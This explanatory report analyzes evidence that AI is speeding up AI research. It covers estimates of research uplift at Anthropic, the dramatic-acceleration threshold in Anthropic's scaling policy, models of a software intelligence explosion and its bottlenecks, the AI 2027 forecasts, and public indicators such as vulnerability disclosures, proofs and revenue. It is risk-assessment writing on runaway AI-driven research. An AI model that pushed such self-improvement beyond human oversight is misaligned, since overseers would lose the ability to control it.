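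The first step separates effective compute into two factors, training compute and improvements in algorithms (which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers"). AI can speed up the search for better algorithms, but in this argument training compute keeps growing as before. Suppose a laboratory makes 10 units of progress a year, half from additional training compute and half from better algorithms. To make 20 units with the same growth in training compute, it needs 15 from algorithms instead of 5, three times as many. If training compute supplies only a third of the progress, say 4 units out of 12, then doubling the total to 24 requires 20 from algorithms instead of 8, which is 2.5 times as many.

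Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 for this step but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. METR's central estimates imply a figure in the lower half of that range. If AI alone has raised the overall pace to 1.72 times its earlier level, algorithmic progress must be about 2.4 times as fast in the first example above and 2.1 times as fast in the second.

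Next, Cotra considers what algorithmic progress requires. Researchers need experiment compute to test their ideas, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. She uses a simple Cobb-Douglas formula, the same kind that Kwa applied to code and other work, and gives labor and experiment compute equal weight:

algorithmic progress = labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. "Labor" here means researcher uplift, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

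The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only as fast as before. AI therefore has to supply more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of faster progress.

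An example shows how the estimate can rise that far. Suppose each year's worth of normal algorithmic progress doubles the labor needed to maintain the pace, and the laboratory doubles its staff every year to keep up. AI then makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 2.5², or about 6.3. After six months, the laboratory has made 1.25 years' worth of progress, so it needs about 2.4 times as much labor as at the start, but its staff has grown only 1.4-fold. AI has to make up the difference, which raises the required uplift to about 10.5. If difficulty grew more slowly, the required uplift would be closer to 6.

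Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and correcting for the same error would reduce 12 to about 8.6, which still fits her estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, so an uplift of 5 or 20 would also be compatible with her reasoning.

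The estimate depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with experiment compute. The table repeats the second step with different exponents for labor and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Exponent for labor | Uplift needed for algorithmic progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 39 | 81 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
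| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Earlier estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace differ, but they fall within the range of this table. Anthropic's statement in April implied about 40, which would make sense if labor had an exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt's figure was about 5. Kwa (2026) guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of AI research and development overall. The formula gives the same uplift for doubling the pace of algorithmic progress if the exponent is 0.55. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to choose confidently among these exponents.

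Cotra's calculation also assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. If it has grown faster, researchers need less uplift to produce the same acceleration.

### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on November 28, Tadepalli (2026) challenges METR's figure of 80%. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls R&D compute.

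Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt, who had discussed the effect of Mythos for Redwood Research:

software progress = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Researchers who become more productive have more ideas to test. If their laboratory has no more chips than before, each idea gets less computing power, so an extra chip becomes more useful. Under this formula, a laboratory that pays the same price for every additional chip should add chips until its experiment compute has grown by the same factor as its labor. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this.

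Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive:

- With experiment compute on its old trend, software progress becomes 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66 times as fast.
- If experiment compute also grows to 2.5 times its old trend, this adds a further factor of 2.5^0.45, or about 1.51.
- Together they make progress 1.66 × 1.51, or 2.5 times as fast.

Because the two factors multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit according to their exponents, giving 55% to AI and 45% to experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the 80% METR credited to AI therefore becomes 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute, while the other 20% remains unexplained.

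METR may have already counted some of the effect of extra experiment compute in those last 20 percentage points. AI's share stays below half only if experiment compute explains less than about 11 of them. If it explained all 20, and the formula's division applied to the whole acceleration, AI's share would be 55%, still well below 80%.

The argument also undermines the case for tenfold uplift. For algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, the formula requires an uplift of 5.3 if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 if compute grows by the same factor as labor. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would raise both figures. Still, an uplift of 2.5 is close to Kwa's July estimate, and if that figure were right, the 12 that staff reported would be far too high.

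The weakest assumption is that additional experiment compute costs the same however much Anthropic already uses. To get more, the company has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training new models and serving customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli concedes that this cost probably rises, but calculates that it would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of experiment compute for AI's share to reach 80%. At that rate, a laboratory whose researchers became four times as productive would find it worthwhile to increase experiment compute by only about half, instead of quadrupling it. Tadepalli adds that if labor and compute are poor substitutes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

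Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research. For AI to get 80% of the credit, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since the company's managers presumably discuss every month how to allocate computing power.

METR's figure could also be defended by arguing that labor matters far more than the formula assumes, but Tadepalli replies that this would take an extreme split, such as 90% for labor and 10% for compute. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AI companies spend less on research staff than on research computing. If companies spend according to what each input contributes, labor's exponent should be lower than 0.55, which would reduce AI's share further.

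Some comments in METR's interviews fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said that ideas and computing power held them back, but writing code no longer did. These comments show why extra compute for experiments would have been valuable, but not how much of it the researchers received.

According to Josh You's rough figures in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That growth could include a large increase in experiment compute, but the total also covers training and serving customers. Tadepalli's argument also depends on experiment compute having grown faster after October 2025 than before, and steady fourfold annual growth would not be an acceleration.

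Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing its monthly experiment compute since March 2024. It already proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, but its own first snapshot covers too short a period to show a change in growth.

Some of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. Suppose Anthropic added the chips only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run. Without AI, it would have gained neither the extra productivity nor the extra chips, so it would be reasonable to credit AI with the whole increase in pace from 1 to 2.5. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have reasoned this way. But if a government held experiment compute to its old trend and left the AI in place, the pace in the example would fall from 2.5 to 1.66. Tadepalli therefore thinks the analysis strengthens the case for limits on research computing, such as those the AI Futures Project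 proposes.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

How to divide the credit also matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles the dangers of more capable models. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

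1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. This is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold covers the danger of a large acceleration before AI can do research without people. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for missing this danger.

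Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states in its section on the updated threshold that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, but the policy compares progress with an earlier period. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have fallen to 0.8 times its old pace. An actual pace of 1.6 times the old one would then be twice as fast as without AI, but would still fall short of the policy's first condition.

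METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

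METR is right about this. "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a precision that nobody had, though it may have been an honest summary of Anthropic's best guess. METR's own estimate of the pace had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which makes the difference between 1.97 and 2 meaningless.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day as the main assessment, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes serious.

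Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's estimates are close to the first condition's threshold of two. Its overall judgment is a factor of about two, and its main estimate from Anthropic's index is 1.9. The condition also counts acceleration that Anthropic *expects*, so the company could meet it before the measured pace reaches two. The baseline adds uncertainty. METR's earlier period ends in October 2025, when AI was already helping Anthropic's engineers. If that help had sped up progress, comparing the current pace with a still earlier period would give a larger factor. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher than the average over METR's whole period and would then give a smaller factor.

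The second condition, read strictly, might require AI alone to double the pace. On METR's central figures, AI alone raises it about 1.7-fold, or 1.4-fold if AI's share is 44% instead of 80%. On this reading, Anthropic would not have met the condition in either case, but "may imminently meet" would be a fair description if AI's contribution was still growing.

Cotra's conclusion fits a looser reading of the policy, in which the overall pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible main cause. METR's estimate of 80% comfortably meets that standard. Tadepalli's argument makes it less clear whether the standard was met, because the policy treats AI and faster growth in computing power as alternative causes, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic needed both. It is unclear how to apply the policy when a company buys more chips because its AI has found more uses for them.

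## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

A laboratory can double its pace once and then hold the new pace for years. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. At that steady pace, they gain 60 points in three years. If the pace instead doubles again every year, they gain 20, 40 and then 80 points, for a total of 140. The two cases look the same after the first year. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before covers roughly one year, so it fits both.

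Which case applies depends on how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible, and how much that research improves AI further. Economists and forecasters have estimated both, mostly from limited data.

### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which the research organization Forethought published in March 2025. Software here means everything that improves AI without additional chips, such as algorithms, training methods and data. The model assumes that AI already does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome then depends on the returns to software research, r, defined as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

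The dividing line for r is 1, as it is for Burtsev's reproduction number, because better software also enlarges the workforce. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but if r is exactly 1, the workforce has doubled too, so the next doubling takes the same amount of time.

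If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the workforce 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as large. The next doubling requires twice the work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 13% less time. If r is 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.74 times as large, and the next doubling takes 15% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of cumulative effort | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 0.8 |
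|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 20.9 |

With r at 0.8, software keeps improving but ever more slowly, even though AI does all the research. With r at 1.2, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that friction usually bends such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. So r can't stay above one forever, and Erdil in effect doubts that it would stay there long enough.

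Davidson's follow-up with Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range allows for anything from a speed-up that soon dies out to one that accelerates extremely fast. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI research, also with wide uncertainty.

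In the GovAI paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's values of r to project progress after full automation. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress.

The timing depends heavily on r and on the pace at the start. If software efficiency is tripling every year when full automation begins, the simple model reaches a tenfold pace after 1.7 years with r at 1.9 and after almost five years with r at 1.2. If efficiency is growing ninefold a year at the start, it takes half as long in each case.

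### When people still do part of the work

Full automation hasn't happened, so Eth and Davidson's condition can't say whether today's loop sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a condition for partial automation. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The first term, the return to research, is r again. The second is how much more research a laboratory does when its AI gets slightly better, and the third is how much better AI gets when algorithms become more efficient. In Eth and Davidson's model, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so the second and third terms multiply to one and the product of all three is r.

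The economists set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with Epoch's index, which rises about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. With these values, the condition holds if each additional point lets a company do at least 15% more research. That compounds to roughly a doubling over 4.5 points, so whenever algorithms become twice as efficient, the resulting AI has to roughly double the amount of research the company does.

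To see whether uplift grows by the 15% per point needed to reach the threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure from Anthropic's staff poll. On those assumptions, uplift grew by 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold uplift at the end.

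The 9% may be far too high. Replacing the poll's 4 with Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 lowers it to under 3% per point, about a fifth of what the loop needs, which is close to Naam's position. Even a correct uplift figure overstates the gain in research, because research requires more than labor.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the economists think the return has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift at Anthropic really rose from 4 in the spring to 12 in October, and its models improved by no more than about eight points, the company met the 15% condition over that period. But both uplift figures are self-reported and may be answers to different questions.

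The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The table shows what some of them imply if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

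At tenfold, the loop would already have passed the threshold, even on the 9% estimate. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Their conclusion is fair given their numbers, though better data could easily overturn it.

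### Growth spurts

Even a loop that passes the threshold can drop below it again. The economists combine human labor, AI labor and experiment compute into a single measure of research effort. If these inputs are good substitutes, plentiful AI labor can make up for a shortage of chips or people. If they are complements, additional AI researchers wait for chips or human decisions, and each improvement in AI adds less research than the last. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which is true using changes in wages and computing prices, but their results were inconclusive.

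Partial automation can produce a temporary growth spurt for a similar reason. Suppose a training run has two stages that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second, halving its time every year. The total falls from 100 hours to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.3. Efficiency rises by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, and the run can never take less than 50 hours. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimizing it can at most double its speed.

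The economists expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. They also think that in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up in such narrow abilities than in the broad abilities most of the economy needs.

When the research loop is too weak to accelerate progress alone, revenue can help by paying for more data centers, as Altman described. In the economists' model, the strengths of the loops add up. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue had a combined strength of 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. This acceleration would depend on a growing supply of chips, so it would not be a software explosion, and it could go only as fast as companies can build data centers.

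### Ideas that get harder to find

In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The returns r already include this effect, so an r above one means that the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty.

However, the estimates of r could be a poor guide to a sudden expansion of the research workforce, because they come from research communities that grew a few-fold each year. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. A million copies that start at once may duplicate one another's work, and some research has to happen in sequence.

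### Computing power for experiments and training

In a software explosion, the number of chips stays fixed, but researchers still need compute to test their ideas. The formula Cotra used weights labor and experiment compute equally, so doubling the AI workforce raises research effort only 1.41-fold. If the top of Ho and Whitfill's range for r, 1.9, applied to total research effort, the return to labor alone would be half that, or 0.95, just short of one.

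The reply is that better software also lets a laboratory do more with the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind, which would bring the return back up to 1.9. This holds only while those experiments stay informative. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small tests may be a poor guide to what works in a much bigger model. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do it. The paper calls the evidence mixed, and this is probably the most important of the open questions, because the answer alone could determine whether r is above or below one.

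A shortage of *training* compute could be a separate obstacle. Much of the past progress in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose that raising A, the quality of the algorithms, increases capability only up to a limit set by T, the training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Real algorithms surely aren't this extreme, but if compute limits their benefits in a similar way, automated researchers could invent excellent methods that their own laboratory can't yet use.

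Training data may run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Reinforcement learning gets around this in mathematics, coding and much of AI research, but less easily in biology, where experiments are slow and expensive.

### Training time

A large training run can take three months or more, and researchers can't build on a model until its run finishes. If runs stayed that long, a laboratory could complete at most four generations a year, however fast its AI produced ideas. The AI Futures Project added retraining time to its forecasting model for the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

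Laboratories can reduce the delay in two ways. They can keep improving a finished model with further post-training, which takes less time than starting again. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If software becomes three times as efficient, a one-month run on the same chips can match what used to take three months, although the laboratory gives up the better model that a full-length run would have produced. Nobody outside the companies has direct evidence of how much either method can reduce the delay.

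### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can do only 90% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at tenfold. That would seriously limit an explosion, but a laboratory whose models are improving at twice their old pace is still far from the cap. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The limit also rises as AI learns more of the work. It is twentyfold when AI can do 95% of the work and fortyfold at 97.5%, so each doubling requires AI to take over half of the remaining human work. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues modeled a world in which AI automates research on both software and hardware, and found that fast enough automation could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. The speed required depends on which tasks prove hard to automate, and there are hardly any data on that. Choosing between research projects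 may be one such task, since newer models improved little at judging safety proposals.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She writes in her essay's subtitle that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". By default, she expects researchers to speed up further as AI improves. She had estimated that AI was already making them roughly ten times as fast, enough to do most of a year's work in a month.

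Compounding could produce such a date. Suppose the pace doubles each time a laboratory makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. Once the pace has reached twice the old one, the next year's worth of progress takes six months, the one after that takes three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. If this continued indefinitely, the intervals would add up to twelve months, by which time progress would in theory be infinitely fast.

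This result depends almost entirely on the assumption. If the pace instead doubles once per calendar year, the next twelve months would bring about 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is dramatic but far less than an explosion. We can't tell from the doubling observed at Anthropic which rule is closer to the truth, or whether either holds.

The faster rule would also require far more labor. Under Cotra's formula, uplift has to at least quadruple each time the pace doubles, so it would have to rise from 10 to 640 in under eleven months, and higher still as ideas get harder to find. If Tadepalli is right that additional experiment compute explains much of the recent acceleration, the laboratory would also need to multiply its research chips on the same schedule, and no company could buy them that quickly. The extrapolation, which Cotra calls "naive", is a useful warning of how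 little time there might be if nothing slows the loop down, but it is a weak forecast.

### The schedule of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a dated schedule in which AI automates coding and then the rest of AI research. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In mid-2026, the project estimated that real-world progress had moved at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

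The project's own forecasts were more cautious than its scenario. They centered on the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The mid-2026 update shortened the forecasts again, but only slightly. By its calculation, the milestone would come in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

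The project now relies mainly on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The table varies current uplift and keeps his other two numbers.

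| Coding uplift at the start | Months until it reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 44 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 21 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 13 |
| 10 | 5 |

The last row uses Cotra's November estimate, which covers all research work, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows. Her estimate matters so much because, if uplift had already reached 10, the Automated Coder would be months away on this model.

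Kokotajlo found it reassuring that extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. They also disagree among themselves. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, without governments or companies slowing it down.

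In mid-2026, uplift (how much AI accelerates research) was one of the measures furthest behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that by November it was five months ahead. The evidence for this reversal comes mostly from one company, Anthropic, but it concerns the part of the scenario that matters most for a self-sustaining loop. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up research before it could do all of it, and Anthropic's experience so far fits that prediction.

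### Why the GovAI paper calls an explosion possible

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September, before METR's report. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group considers such an explosion far from certain.

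They call it possible because they see a coherent path to it that fits the existing evidence. AI is taking over more of the research, and the best estimates of r are above one. They don't predict it because each of the brakes could still prove strong enough to prevent it. The evidence is mixed on experiment compute, indirect on stubborn tasks, and almost nonexistent on training time. They also think the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

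They cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for this last judgment, so the judgment adds little to that paper's calibration. Eth and Davidson are also among the authors. The long author list shows that people who disagree about a great deal, including some who run AI laboratories, take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't supply the missing measurements.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report a list of metrics, including how each company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists could use those shares to estimate r much better than they can now, and to see whether chips or people are limiting the feedback loop.

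## Signs outside the AI laboratories

Companies don't yet have to report such figures, so outsiders must rely on public evidence: published discoveries, sales, prices and official statistics. These are relevant to different criteria for judging whether the transition has begun.

| What an outsider can watch | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Records for faster algorithms | Speed-up: whether software progress is getting faster |
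| Mathematical proofs and security flaws | Contribution, indirectly: whether AI can do original research, though not AI research itself |
| AI revenue and the rent of AI chips | Whether AI earns enough to pay for the chips that build stronger AI |
| Output, productivity and jobs | Economic transformation |

### Public records of discovery

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in slope in public records of discovery, taking January 2026 as the point from which AI's effects might show. METR counted every advance, whether made by a person or an AI, which avoids arguments about credit. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

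The sharpest change is in cybersecurity. The table gives the number of security flaws that four software projects or companies disclosed. The fourth column scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026, up to the date given | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 10.9 times | at least 46% |
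| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Microsoft's last figure is odd. AI may have found many of those flaws without being credited, or people may be searching harder because they fear attackers who use AI. The extra flaws may also matter less than their number suggests. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose only 10%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, though, so they may still use more of the new ones.

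None of the seven records of algorithmic progress that METR examined shows a clear acceleration. Two of them track the training of small AI models, so they are the closest public equivalent of AI research. One is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and the five contributions attributed to AI account for a fairly small share of that. In the other, which uses an image classifier, an AI system set the latest acknowledged record time with a cut of about 23%, which is not unusual for the contest. The chess engine Stockfish gains around 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, as it has for over a decade, and a language model is credited in only one change to its code, which made the program 0.6% faster.

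METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", since researchers reported in January that a simple model had advanced the record on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that companies and volunteers have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of Mythos use for finding and fixing them. Code that enthusiasts have already tuned for years may also be harder to improve.

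Secrecy is another explanation, and it matters most for the speed-up criterion. A laboratory that finds a better way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with building frontier AI. The flat public records are still evidence against a general acceleration in AI algorithms up to August, but they can't rule out the acceleration that METR later reported inside Anthropic.

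### The proofs of autumn 2026

In mathematics, METR saw a likely acceleration but found it hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers needn't mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on the server did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more coauthors and each paper counted once for every coauthor.

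Counting solutions to problems that mathematicians listed before AI could help is more informative. METR checked several such lists and found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, one of them only in part. It called this weak evidence. On one list, by the mathematician Ben Green, people had already been solving just under two problems a year without AI. The seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, did not help, because the only solution dated from 2002–2003.

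*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

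Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years before 2026, and AI helped to solve two in the following year. At the old rate, the chance of two or more in a single year would be less than one in a thousand. One solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if the true rate had been one problem every five years, the chance would be only about 2%. METR's August verdict of "weak" no longer holds for mathematics.

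AI can lead in mathematics because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99%, and the computer identifies the correct proof without anyone reading the failures. Reliable checking also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning.

A researcher deciding what to study has no such checker. Researchers find out whether they chose well months or years later, if at all, and only for the project they chose. Testing 5,000 directions would mean carrying out 5,000 projects. Picking the Riemann hypothesis didn't require judgment about what to study, because mathematicians had agreed for generations that it was important. AI can therefore prove it and still do little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

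People also did more than pick the problem. The mathematician Levent Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge had already worked with Claude on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the three results METR counted in August. METR warns that expertise can be hidden in the choice of problem, the training of the model and the checking of its answers, even when the instructions to the model are generic.

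The proofs alone don't meet any of the four criteria for onset, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't make the next model better. But they remove one reason to doubt that AI could contribute original ideas to AI research. How much of that research resembles mathematics is still disputed. The training contests are a reason for caution, because progress in them hadn't accelerated by August even though a computer can check their results in minutes.

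### Revenue

Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. It also drives the loop through data centers that Altman described.

Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic was accelerating until the summer of 2026. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, from a yearly rate of $30 billion to $105 billion. The combined figure matters because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI.

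The latest figures show slower growth. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was about $81 billion on October 31, according to the company's share-sale filing, as reported in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Press reports had put it at $65 billion at the end of July. That is a rise of about 25% in three months, a pace that would produce 2.4-fold growth over a year, compared with ninefold growth in 2025. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

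Anthropic's run rate is volatile. The company multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Ehsan calculates that it rose 14% in October alone. Reported revenue, which is steadier, grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic tells investors to expect run-rate growth to slow, possibly by a lot.

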